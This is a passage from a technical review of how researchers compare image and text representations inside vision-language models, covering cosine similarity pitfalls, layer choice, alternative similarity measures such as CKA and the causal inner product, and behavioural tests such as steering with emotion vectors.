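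Averaging can produce the anomaly. Suppose a photograph has 32 apple patches with a cosine of 0.3 with the word, and 224 background patches with a cosine of −0.1. The average is −0.05. An image of white noise whose patches all score 0 then has a higher average than the photograph, but a lower maximum. If the patches' activations have equal length, averaging them before taking the cosine also gives the photograph a negative score.

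The anomaly did not appear in InternVL 3 8B, another vision-language model. Its similarity curves were smoother, and both the average and the maximum similarity were higher for the matching fruit at every layer. The low scores in Gemma's middle layers are therefore not a general property of vision-language models. But the two models differ in size, training data and image encoder, so the comparison doesn't show which difference explains the anomaly.

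The test also covers only two fruits, and a colour difference could explain much of the match. To test more concepts, Wybitul and colleagues used a method that doesn't need a collection of photographs.

### Making an image to match a word

The method creates an image whose activation is as similar as possible to a word's concept vector at a chosen layer. For "Jupiter" at layer 10, it works as follows:

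1. Compute the centred activation for "Jupiter" at layer 10.
2. Start with a grey image of 448 × 448 pixels.
3. Change the image in small steps that raise the cosine between its pooled activation and the concept vector.
4. After 600 steps, ask a different model, GPT-5, what the image shows.

The image needs to be identified by a different model because optimisation can produce patterns that raise the cosine similarity in Gemma without looking like anything. To discourage this, Wybitul and colleagues built the image from components at many resolutions, from 8 × 8 pixels upwards, and randomly shifted it and added noise at each optimisation step. If GPT-5 recognises Jupiter in the image, the word's activation at that layer must contain information that corresponds to a picture of Jupiter.

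They tested more than 100 concepts at seven layers of Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5 answered ten times per image, with a hint such as "What animal is in the image?" The approximate recognition rates were:

| Category | Layers 1, 5 and 10 | Layers 25 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons | 50–75% | little or none |
| Animals | 40–50% | 15–25% |
| Activities | 40–50% | little or none |
| Emotions | 30–60% | little or none |
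| Celebrations, cities | 25% | 15–25% |
| Objects, sports, school subjects | 25% | little or none |
| Famous people, nationalities | near 0 | near 0 |

At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell sharply in nearly all the categories where it had been high in earlier layers, and it was close to 0 for animals. These layers are in the range where white noise scored higher than fruit. In InternVL, which Wybitul and colleagues tested only on animals, recognition stayed high in the middle layers.

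The settings differed between layers, which makes some comparisons uncertain. Layers 1, 5 and 30 had a lower learning rate and a patch weighting that concentrated on the most similar patches. But layers 10, 15 and 20 shared the same settings, and GPT-5 still recognised about 40% of the animals at layer 10, so the settings don't explain the collapse. Replacing the weighted average with a plain one didn't remove the collapse, but it lowered recognition of animals at layer 1 from over 50% to 35%.

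The category hints make the results look stronger. Without them, only animals were consistently recognisable, at about 45% in layers 1 and 5. Objects reached 25% in those layers and 40% in layer 10, while most other categories had almost no recognisable images. Wybitul and colleagues argue that guessing can't explain the recognition rates with hints, because most categories have dozens of possible answers. But there are only four seasons, so always answering "summer" would score 25%.

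The results for animals also show how uncertain the percentages are. In layers 25 and 30, the reported recognition rate for animals was higher without hints (35–40%) than with them, although a hint shouldn't make an animal harder to recognise. With only ten animals in the test, differences of 10 or 20 percentage points between layers may mean little.

Some of the images contained writing instead of a picture of the concept. This happened from layer 1 onwards and was common among the objects and cities that GPT-5 recognised without hints. An image with the word "Paris" on it is evidence that Gemma connects written words in pictures with text tokens, but not that it connects the word with a view of the city. Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many successes were of this kind.

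The optimisation may fail to find a recognisable image even when one matches the concept vector, so the recognition rates are a lower bound on how often such a match exists. The near-zero rates for famous people therefore don't show that Gemma fails to connect a face with a name. When the optimisation succeeds, it shows that some recognisable image is close to the concept vector, but ordinary photographs of the same concept could still be far from it.

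### Nearest words from other layers

All the direct comparisons so far pair an image with text from the same layer. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead let a visual token match text activations from any of eight layers. They ran about 3 million short descriptions of photographs through a language model and stored activations for the words in context. For each visual token, they found the five stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to it. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words related to the patch or to the image around it.

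Krojer and colleagues applied this method, LatentLens, to 15 vision-language models. They compared it with the logit lens, which uses the model's final decoder, and the embedding lens, which compares visual tokens with the word vectors that enter the first layer. On average across models and layers, GPT-5 found a related word for 68% of visual tokens with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens.

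Nine of the models each paired one of three language models with one of three image encoders, and only the adapter between them was trainable. With the logit lens, fewer than 25% of visual tokens had a related word in the lower layers of any of the nine. In the three models based on OLMo-7B, this share rose to 60–80% in layers 24 and 30. With LatentLens, it stayed between 60% and 85% at every layer in almost all nine models. The same models therefore appear to align visual tokens with words either late or from the start, depending on the method.

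Visual tokens in early layers were often closest to text activations from later layers, a pattern that Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap. In OLMo-7B with the SigLIP image encoder, most of the nearest text activations for visual tokens entering the first layer came from layer 8. In Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, the nearest text activations came from layer 16 regardless of the visual token's layer. Visual tokens changed little from layer to layer, so they could remain closest to the same layer of text.

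One likely reason is that visual tokens have already passed through an image encoder, while words enter the language model without any context. In PaliGemma2-10B and Qwen2-VL-2B, *Process then Retrieve* finds "iphone" and "macbook" among the nearest neighbours of the initial vector for "apple". The activations for a photograph of the fruit may be closer to those for "apple" after a few layers have processed the word in a phrase such as "a red apple on a table". Comparing the image and the text at layer 1 can therefore understate what they have in common.

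LatentLens counts a visual token as a match if any of its five nearest neighbours is a related word, even if that word describes something elsewhere in the image or an abstract association. A common word such as "white" could sometimes match by luck. The 68% is therefore not the share of visual tokens whose nearest neighbour is the correct concept. GPT-5 judged the matches, and its judgements agreed with those of human annotators in 84% of cases.

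The nearest words also depended on how the adapter was trained. When Krojer and colleagues retrained one adapter from a different random start, on average only 2.5 of the five nearest words stayed the same, though the words remained similar in meaning. When they trained the adapter to answer only whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, the share of visual tokens with a related word fell from 72% to 38%. So early alignment with descriptive words depends partly on training the model to describe pictures.

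In Krojer and colleagues' examples, the cosine similarity with the nearest text usually rises in deeper layers, even though the share of tokens with a related word stays fairly stable across layers. A rising curve such as Shukor and Cord's can therefore reflect a general increase in scores rather than more patches matching the right words.

### Do images and text merge?

Suharitdamrong and colleagues examined whether image and text activations occupy the same region of activation space, which is a separate question from whether an image of an apple matches its word. They projected the activations onto three principal components. In the LLaVA arrangement, where visual tokens join the text sequence, the two groups formed separate cones in the middle layers and merged by the final layers. With layer-wise injection, which supplies a new projection of the image at each layer, the groups remained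 separate throughout.

The same study used CKA, which ignores rotation and scale, to measure how the set of visual tokens changed between layers. In the LLaVA arrangement, visual tokens changed smoothly and mostly in the later layers, while text tokens changed mostly in the early ones. With layer-wise injection, the visual representations changed abruptly between layers because no residual stream connected the separate projections. The high similarity of visual tokens between adjacent layers therefore depends partly on how the image enters the model.

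Shukor and Cord found that image and text tokens stayed separate, while Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that they merged. Training may explain the difference, since Shukor and Cord kept the language model's weights fixed and Suharitdamrong and colleagues trained the image encoder, adapter and language model together. The merging result also comes mostly from a language model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and groups that overlap in three dimensions may still be separate in others.

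Even if image and text activations merged, that wouldn't show that matching concepts are close. If all photographs move into the region that text occupies, the apple photograph may still be as close to "carburettor" as to "apple". Wang and colleagues also found that random noise can be as similar to text as a photograph is in deep layers, which is another reason for caution.

### What explains the disagreement?

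The choice of metric explains much of the dispute over early and late alignment. Krojer and colleagues found both patterns in the same models with different metrics, so a late rise in the logit lens doesn't show that earlier layers lack a match. The autoencoder result is harder to interpret because reconstruction error depends on everything in the activation, not only the shared concepts. Neither result rules out the early match that Wybitul and colleagues found.

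Token position probably explains some of the remaining difference, since Wybitul and colleagues took the activation at the word itself and Wu and colleagues took it at the last token for their translations. Comparing the two positions on the same concepts in the same model would show how much of the difference token position explains.

The failure in the middle layers depends on both the model and the metric. It appears in Gemma 3 4B but not in InternVL 3 8B, and within Gemma it affects averaged patches much more than the best single patch. The adapter that learned only "top" and "bottom" shows that training also matters.

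The evidence supports early matches for some concepts in several models, but it doesn't show that alignment is complete at layer 1. Later layers can add context, change which parts of a concept match, or make the concept easier for the final decoder to read. The layer where alignment appears to happen depends on whether a study measures the presence of a match or the output decoder's ability to read it.

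### Can researchers choose a layer in advance?

No fixed layer or fraction of depth is reliable across models. At layer 17, the midpoint of Gemma 3 4B, averaged photographs of apples score lower than white noise, even though the semantic hub hypothesis suggests using a layer near the middle. Xing and colleagues mostly used a layer two-thirds of the way through, which in Gemma is about layer 23, just outside the anomaly. Layer 1 works for some concepts in Gemma, but it can be a poor choice if the text activation comes from the end of a sentence.

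A plateau in the adjacent-layer curve is no better as a guide. In PaliGemma-3B, *Process then Retrieve* finds a large change in text tokens at layer 7, in the middle of the plateau for visual tokens, so the similarity between a picture and a word can still change there. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the corresponding change comes at layer 1, so the location differs between models.

A plateau in the margin between matched and mismatched pairs is more useful, if researchers find it with one set of concepts and test it on another. They could use apples, buses and dogs to choose the layer, token position and pooling method, then keep those choices fixed for pears, trains and cats. White noise can serve as an additional control, because two fruits could both score lower than noise even when the margin between them is positive.

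Comparing image activations from one layer with text activations from another, as LatentLens does, may reveal matches that a same-layer comparison misses. It also creates many more chances to find a high score by luck. A model with 34 layers has 34 same-layer comparisons but 1,156 possible pairs of layers, so correcting for the number of comparisons matters even more.

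## Does the cosine measure the right geometry?

Even after researchers correct a similarity score for common components, chance and noise, the cosine may still be the wrong measure. It gives every dimension of an activation the same weight, though a network may use some dimensions far more than others. It also compares only two vectors at a time, while part of what makes a concept "apple" may lie in how it relates to "pear" and "bus".

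### Rescaling that changes only the cosine

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems that learn one vector for each user and one for each item. The dot product of the two vectors predicts how much the user will like the item. If every item vector doubles in one dimension and every user vector halves in it, the predictions stay the same, but the angles between items change. Here is one user with two items:

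| Version | User | Apples | Oranges | Predictions | Cosine of apples and oranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First dimension of items doubled, second halved | (1, 2) | (2, 0.5) | (2, −0.5) | 3 and 1 | 0.88 |
| First dimension of items halved, second doubled | (4, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, −2) | 3 and 1 | −0.88 |

All three versions make the same predictions, but apples and oranges look unrelated in the first, alike in the second and opposite in the third.

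Whether a trained model has this freedom depends on how training penalizes large numbers. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties. The first applies to the products of the user and item vectors, which are the same in all three versions, so training doesn't favor any version. The second applies to the user vectors and item vectors separately. In the example, their squared lengths add up to 9, 13.5 and 24.75 in the three versions. Exactly one rescaling minimizes this sum, and it gives a cosine of 0.33. The second penalty therefore makes the cosine unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether this value is the best measure of how alike two items are.

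In a model with as many dimensions as items, one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and three permitted rescalings produced very different item similarities.

### Does a transformer have the same freedom?

Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but they tested only linear models. In a transformer, normalisation removes much of the freedom to rescale dimensions. Before each layer reads the residual stream, it typically divides the activation by a number proportional to the activation's length. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. Doubling the first dimension turns them into (6, 4) and (8, 3), with lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5, so normalisation divides them by different amounts. A later matrix can halve the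 first dimension again, but no single matrix can undo the different divisions for all inputs, so the rescaling would change the model's output. Rotations can still leave the output unchanged in many models, but they don't affect cosines.

In a few places, dimensions can still be rescaled without changing the model's output. Normalisation divides an activation by its length, then multiplies each dimension by a trained gain. The model then multiplies the result by a matrix, so doubling one gain and halving the matching weights in the matrix doesn't change the output. Cosines between activations recorded after the gain are therefore as arbitrary as those in the table, but this doesn't affect cosines in the residual stream before it. Queries and keys have the same problem in models that don't normalise them, because attention uses only their dot products.

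CLIP differs because it scales its output vectors to length 1 during training and uses their cosine as its prediction. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) points out that normalising removes the freedom to rescale only when it is done during training. Steck and colleagues' argument therefore applies only weakly to the cosine between a CLIP image vector and a CLIP text vector. It applies more strongly to activations inside an adapter-based model, where the training objective does not include their cosine.

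*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends relying on quantities that no invertible linear change of coordinates can alter. Activations alone provide very few such quantities. Such a change can turn any three linearly independent vectors into any other three, so it can give "apple", "orange" and "bus" any cosines that three such vectors can have. A workable measure also needs information about how the network uses its activations.

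### An inner product from the output vocabulary

Park and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in 2024. A language model has an output vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary, and it scores the word by taking the dot product with the final activation λ(x):

probability of word y after input x ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

In this space, a concept such as male–female is a direction that leads from "king" to "queen". According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), Park and colleagues require that the directions of causally separable concepts be at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary freely without the other, as a word's gender and its language can. The ordinary dot product need not satisfy this, so they replace it with a causal inner product. Their example uses Σ, the covariance matrix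 of the output vectors, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction:

for output vectors: γᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ′

This is the ordinary dot product after whitening, with the whole vocabulary as the baseline. Activations need the opposite treatment. The change of coordinates in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) stretches activations wherever it shrinks output vectors, so that the word scores stay the same. With Σ as above, this gives

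for activations: λᵀ Σ λ′

In the earlier example, the apple photograph had activation (10, 1) and the orange photograph had (10, −1). Their cosine was 0.98, although the next layer used only the second number. If the output vectors have a variance of 0.0001 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, the new inner product of the two activations is 100 × 0.0001 − 1 = −0.99. Each activation has a squared length of 1.01, so the adjusted cosine is −0.98.

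The adjusted cosine is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the scores that the two inputs give to each word. The quantity λᵀΣλ′ is the covariance of those scores, and dividing it by the lengths gives the correlation. Two activations are similar by this measure if they raise and lower the scores of the same words. Rescaling the dimensions has no effect, because it leaves every word score unchanged.

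For a photograph and a word, this would test whether the two vectors make the same next words more likely, rather than whether they point the same way. That comparison is sensible at the last position of a prompt. It is less suitable at the word "apple" itself, where the vector may make "pie" and "juice" more likely, or at an image patch, where LLaVA's training gives the model no next word to predict. Like the logit lens, it is also biased towards late layers. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Park's inner product is defined for the fixed output vocabulary and proposes one for activations, chosen so that their basic components are at right angles.

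The causal inner product also isn't enough by itself to determine which concepts are separable. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) interprets values near 0 between two concepts as a sign of separability and larger values as a sign of a remaining association. This interpretation depends on Σ being the right correction, but Σ gives a rare fragment of a surname the same weight as "fruit".

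### The cosine as a sum over meanings

A less drastic option is to keep the cosine and examine the terms it sums. Single dimensions of an activation rarely have a clear meaning. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) get more interpretable dimensions with independent component analysis (ICA), which centres and whitens the vectors, then rotates them to make the new coordinates as statistically independent as possible. They name each axis after the words with the highest values on it.

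In GloVe, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers, "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485 after this treatment. On an axis for the spectrum, the two words have values of 0.535 and 0.554, whose product contributes 0.296 to the total. A chemistry axis contributes another 0.030. Only these two contributions pass a significance test that corrects for testing 300 axes. The other 298 axes together add 0.159, so naming the significant axes leaves about a third of the similarity unexplained. Principal component analysis gives the same total but spreads it over many axes that are hard to interpret.

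Breaking down the cosine between a picture and a word by axis could distinguish a match on fruit from a match on redness, even if both produced a cosine of 0.4. This would require axes that mean the same thing for images and text. Yamagiwa and colleagues found over 100 axes that matched across GloVe and four language models, but all five are text models. Whitening also changes the cosine before the breakdown, so the parts explain the whitened cosine, not the raw one.

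### Comparing relations among many concepts

Other measures assess whether the activations for photographs of apples, oranges and buses relate to one another as those for the words do, even if the activations for an apple photograph and the word "apple" point in different directions.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** measures the dissimilarity between every pair of concepts, once for photographs and once for words, then correlates the two tables of results. Suppose the pairs apple–orange, orange–bus and apple–bus have cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for words, and 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90 for photographs. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the photographs' cosines are all close to the maximum. But with only three concepts, the order would match by chance one time in six.

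**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** uses tables of dot products. If X contains the centred image vectors, with one row per concept, and Y the centred word vectors in the same order, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the cosine between the two tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ when each table is written out as one long vector. CKA is therefore open to saturation too, because a few directions with large variance can dominate both tables.

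**Orthogonal alignment** finds the rotation or reflection R that brings the image vectors as close as possible to the word vectors. Researchers fit R on some concepts and test it on others. For example, an R fitted on apples, buses and dogs should also move the image vectors for pears close to the word vector for "pear".

The measures differ in what they ignore:

| Measure | What it ignores |
|---|---|
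| RSA with rank correlation | Rotation, uniform rescaling and the size of differences between similarities |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform rescaling and a shift of all vectors; weak directions count for little |
| Orthogonal alignment | Rotation and reflection |
| Neighbour overlap | Everything except which items are nearest to each other |

All four measures can give a perfect score even when every photograph's vector is at right angles to its word's vector. A perfect score means that the two sets have the same shape, but a vector from one set would still have to be rotated before it could replace a vector from the other. A high score for the whole set is also weak evidence about any one concept, such as apples, because only 99 of the 4,950 pairs among 100 concepts include it.

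### Why a few concepts are easy to fit

Suppose a researcher has an image vector and a word vector for each of 100 concepts in Gemma 3 12B, and each vector contains 3,840 numbers. An unrestricted linear map from image vectors to word vectors has 3,840² adjustable numbers, about 14.7 million, but has to match only 384,000. If the 100 image vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some linear map sends each one exactly to its word vector. Such a map would also exist if the researcher randomly reassigned the words to the images.

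A rotation has less freedom, since it can't change angles or lengths. But unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly all at right angles to one another. One such set looks much like any other, so a rotation can bring two unrelated sets close together. CKA has the same weakness. Gröger and colleagues show that its chance level grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. For unrelated vectors that vary evenly over d dimensions, the average works out at about

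d / (n + d)

for n concepts. With d = 3,840 and n = 100, that is 0.97. If the vectors really vary along only 50 directions, it is still 0.33. Gröger and colleagues find that measures based on orthogonal alignment have a similar dependence on width. A good fit on the concepts used for fitting is therefore weak evidence, and held-out concepts or shuffled pairs are needed to interpret it.

### Shared structure between vision and language

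Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, compared 14 vision models with 14 language models that had been trained separately. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's vectors over many photographs and a language model's vectors over Wikipedia sentences. They fitted an orthogonal map from the vision vectors to the language vectors on 70% of the concepts, then checked whether the mapped vectors for the other 30% landed near the right word among 79,059 candidates.

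With the best pair, the image network ResNet152 and the language model OPT-30B, the right word was among the 100 nearest for 64% of concepts, compared with 0.15% by chance. Aligning images with only each word's length and frequency gave 0.6%, and aligning a language model with a shuffled copy of itself gave 0.11%. Results were better with larger language models, and were well above chance with as few as 297 training pairs.

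Much of this success comes from matching coarse categories. Li and colleagues observe that the 100 nearest words roughly correspond to a broad semantic class. The right word was among the ten nearest for about a third of concepts, and in first place for only about one in twenty. For the same pair of models, the success rate was 57% for words with one meaning and 25% for words with four or more, perhaps because averaging over sentences blends the meanings. ResNet152 had learned from labelled images, which may have given it categories similar to those in language. MAE, which learns without labels by filling in missing parts of pictures, scored lower but still far above chance.

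These results fit the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which is that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even across images and text. The semantic hub hypothesis is a related claim about different inputs to a single model. Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance weakened the trend in CKA but not in neighbour overlap. They also found no convergence in the distances between neighbours, so they propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models come to agree on which items are near each other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence for the original hypothesis comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest criteria of agreement, while the hypothesis is about one of the strongest.

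People's similarity judgements show a shared structure too. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space of perceived similarities*, asked 63 participants to arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones were close together, and to do the same with 100 captions of those photographs. The two tables of distances, averaged over participants, had a rank correlation of 0.781. The average correlation between individual participants' tables was only 0.161. Averaging removes noise and personal differences, so the higher figure describes a group consensus. The overlap was already significant in the first session, before participants had seen the other kind of material, so memory of the photographs can't fully explain it. But agreement between people's judgements doesn't show that a model's activations have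 the same structure.

### The case for persistent misalignment

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues argued in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (October 2026) that vision and language can't fully converge at any scale because pictures and text contain different information. They start from two theorems about when a linear map can send every concept's image vector to its word vector.

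If every pair of concepts has the same dot product in both sets, a linear map between the sets exists and preserves all distances. If the dot products differ, no linear map can preserve all distances, but one that changes distances might still exist.

The second gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. A linear map exists exactly when every linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the word vectors:

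if a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ = 0, then a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ = 0

For example, if the image vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", the word vectors must add up in the same way.

To test the first condition, Gideoni and colleagues compared cosines between COCO photographs with cosines between their captions. Two street scenes had an image cosine of 0.96 but a caption cosine of 0.44; one caption was about red double-decker buses and the other about an old building at night. Two photographs of small birds on branches had a caption cosine of 0.97 but an image cosine of −0.06. The image and caption cosines differed by more than 0.4 for about 2% of pairs.

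They also computed the root-mean-square difference between the cosines that two models give to the same pairs of items. Relative to the difference between two text models, which was 0.05, the results were:

| Models compared | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Two text models | 1.0 |
| Two vision models | 1.3 |
| Vision model and text model | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image and text encoders | 2.9 |
| Vision model and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
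| Text model and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |

The last two rows compare models of the same modality, yet their errors are more than three times as large as the error between vision and text, probably because the measure uses raw cosines. If one model gives unrelated photographs an average cosine of 0 and another gives them 0.5, the error is about 0.5 even when both rank all pairs identically. The baseline for the roughly threefold gap between modalities that Gideoni and colleagues emphasise is also unusually low, because the two text models in the first row are closely related members of one family, as are the two vision models in the second. The gap therefore mixes differences in meaning with differences in scale, and a centred comparison would separate them better.

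The test of the second condition used a new dataset of 15,455 analogies between 746 concepts, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", with about 5 to 10 photographs per concept. Every text model had the right answer among its ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. Chance is 1.3%, so the vision models still captured much of the structure. Some of their errors may come from noise, since an average over five photographs is only a rough estimate of a concept like "France".

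The failed analogies cast doubt on a linear map that generalises to new concepts, but they don't prove that no linear map exists. The theorem concerns exact relations between image vectors, and linearly independent vectors have none. A vision model with 768 numbers per image, a common size, can easily have 746 independent concept vectors. A linear map can then send each one exactly to its word, though such a map could amount to a lookup table for those concepts.

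Gideoni and colleagues directly tested whether adapters between a vision model and a language model generalise to concepts missing from the paired training data. They removed a few concepts, such as zebras and pizzas, that each model already recognised on its own. A small captioning model trained this way named the missing concepts in 1.2% of test images, compared with 84.0% after training on the full data. For a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 21.5% and 87.3%. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that some examples of the removed concepts had leaked into the larger model's training data, but they don't rule out that scale helps.

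This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, although the two appear to conflict. Li and colleagues' maps ranked the exact word first for only about 5% of held-out concepts, but they often came close to the right meaning. The failures in Gideoni and colleagues' examples were also close, with a zebra becoming a "black and white striped giraffe" and a pizza becoming a round pie with a crust. Both studies suggest a shared structure that is precise enough to identify the general kind of thing in a picture, but often too coarse to identify exactly what it is.

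No direct reply to the misalignment paper seems to have appeared yet. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of agreement with neighbour overlap, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. They used 1,024 images and their captions, for which chance overlap is about 0.01. With informative captions, separately trained vision and language models had an overlap above 0.3, higher than that between CLIP's two encoders, which were trained together. Models of the same modality reached about 0.5. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the overlap between the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B did not exceed 0.143 at any pair of layers.

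Caption quality also affected how strongly overlap correlated with language models' capability. Across 21 models, the correlation between overlap and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed ones. It was still 0.59 when Herbst and colleagues shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the stronger correlation. This supports Gideoni and colleagues' argument that missing information limits alignment, but it also shows that some of the information is missing because the captions are poor, not because of language itself. Gideoni and colleagues accept that partial convergence is likely and reject only the strong form of the hypothesis.

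### Concepts that need more than one direction

Even a well-chosen inner product compares directions, and some concepts don't have a single direction. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced around the origin, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, and days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. Averaging all seven, the usual way to get a concept vector, gives a vector of length 0, which has no direction. No single vector represents "one day later" either, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the step from Thursday to Friday, with a cosine of −0.90.

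The activations for a concept can also form separate groups. Suppose photographs of whole apples have the activation (1, 0) and photographs of sliced apples have (0, 1). If the word "apple" also has the activation (1, 0), its cosine is 1 with whole apples and 0 with sliced ones. Its cosine with the average of the two groups is 0.71, which describes neither kind of photograph.

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, treat concepts as dense, possibly curved clusters of activations instead of directions. They reduce each layer's activations to 50 dimensions with a method that mainly preserves neighbourhoods, find the clusters, and give each token a degree of membership in each one. To compare two layers or models, they check whether pairs of tokens that share clusters in one also share them in the other. Like RSA, this comparison needs no common coordinate system.

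A test on nine language model checkpoints measured how clearly each layer's best match among its direct neighbours stood out from the other layers. The neighbour's score was on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean with the clusters and 1.3 with linear CKA. In Qwen3 8B, linear CKA was close to saturation across most layers and missed differences that were visible with the clusters. A version of CKA that allows for nonlinear relations reached 1.7, so part of the improvement comes from dropping the assumption of linearity.

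In the median case, however, only 45% of tokens belonged to any cluster, and the rest counted as noise. A dense cluster also isn't necessarily curved, so finding one doesn't show that a single direction would have failed. All nine checkpoints process only text, so these results don't show whether photographs and words for the same concept fall into matching clusters. For a concept like "apple", a simpler check is available. Researchers can compare the word separately with photographs of whole, sliced and growing apples before averaging the photographs.

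## Does similarity predict what the model does?

Cosine similarity doesn't reliably predict whether two activations affect a model's output in the same way. Vectors with a cosine of 0.25 can change a model's answers in nearly the same way, and the correct answers for two images with a cosine above 0.95 can be opposite. Even with a good similarity measure that is corrected for chance, researchers still have to check the model's output.

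### Three behavioural tests

The simplest test is to ask the model the same questions about a photograph of an object and the word for it. If the model has one concept of apple, it should give the same answers for a photograph of an apple as for the word "apple" when asked "Is it edible?", "Does it grow on trees?" and "Does it have a core?"

Answers can agree often even when the inputs share no concept. If a model answers "yes" to 90% of all questions, its answers for two unrelated inputs will still agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). The questions must also distinguish apples from similar things, since a pear gets the same three answers. Some disagreement is expected even when the concept is shared. A photograph of a green apple should change the answer to "What colour is it?", but that doesn't mean the model has two concepts of apple.

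Another test is to check whether the model confuses concepts that have similar activations. If the activations for apples and pears overlap, the model should mistake pears for apples more often than it mistakes buses for apples. This test can show whether cosine similarity tracks a difference that affects the model's answers, but not whether a picture and a word share a concept, because it compares two different concepts.

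The most direct test is steering, which shows whether a text vector has the same effect on the output as the image vector it replaces. Researchers also need to repeat the run with a random vector of the same length, because any large disturbance might change the answer, and to check how the text vector affects other possible answers. If an apple vector makes "apple", "pear" and "bus" all more likely, it may only have made the model more likely to name any object.

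### Emotions in stories and faces

Xing and colleagues compared cosine similarity with steering for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They used Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, three vision-language models with about 8 billion parameters each. Activations in all three models have 4,096 numbers each.

The text vectors came from three sets of short stories, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL. Each set had about 1,200 stories per emotion. In the two sets that Xing and colleagues generated themselves, fewer than 1% of the inspected stories contained the name of the emotion. The image vectors came from two collections of real faces, AffectNet and RAF-DB, and two sets of generated pictures, one of portraits and one of scenes with an emotional atmosphere. Each image set had 3,000 images per emotion, except RAF-DB, which had at most 500.

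For each emotion, Xing and colleagues averaged the activations and subtracted the mean across all six emotions. They then removed the main directions along which neutral stories or images vary, and scaled the resulting vector to length 1. Three story sets, four image sets and three models gave 36 comparisons between text and images. The average cosine between text and image vectors for the same emotion was only 0.15 to 0.31.

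### Is a cosine of 0.2 low?

A cosine of 0.2 is high compared with chance. By the lenient rule for random directions, it is about 13 standard deviations above 0 in 4,096 dimensions. When Xing and colleagues replaced the image vectors with random directions in one of the comparisons, the average cosine was −0.01.

The vectors for different emotions are a better baseline, but centring largely determines their average cosine. The six text vectors add up to zero before scaling, and so do the six image vectors, so the 36 dot products between the two sets also add up to zero. If the vectors have equal lengths and the six matching pairs have an average cosine of 0.2, the 30 mismatched pairs must average −0.04, which makes the gap between the two averages 0.24.

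But 0.2 is low compared with the cosines for the same emotion within one modality, which were 0.60 to 0.71 between vectors from two story sets and 0.30 to 0.68 between vectors from two image sets. In Qwen3-VL, the vectors from Qwen3-Max's stories and from AffectNet had a cosine of 0.21. The same story vectors had a cosine of 0.69 with those from Qwen3-VL's stories, and the AffectNet vectors had a cosine of 0.68 with those from the generated portraits. Even if all the differences between sources within a modality were noise, a rough correction for it would raise the 0.21 to only 0.21/√(0.69 × 0.68), or about 0.31.

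A cosine of 0.2 is strong evidence that two vectors are related, but only 0.2² = 4% of one vector's squared length lies along the other, so it is weak evidence that they are the same.

### Predicting the sixth emotion

Xing and colleagues also tested whether the six emotions relate to one another in the same way in text and images. They fitted an orthogonal alignment on five emotions and applied it to the sixth. For AffectNet and the two generated image sets, the aligned text vector and the image vector for the sixth emotion had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 to 0.53.

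Fitting the alignment on all six emotions gave much higher cosines, 0.89 to 0.98. But replacing the image vectors with random ones still gave cosines as high as 0.86, because such a small set of vectors is easy to fit. The random vectors scored 0.00 on the held-out emotion.

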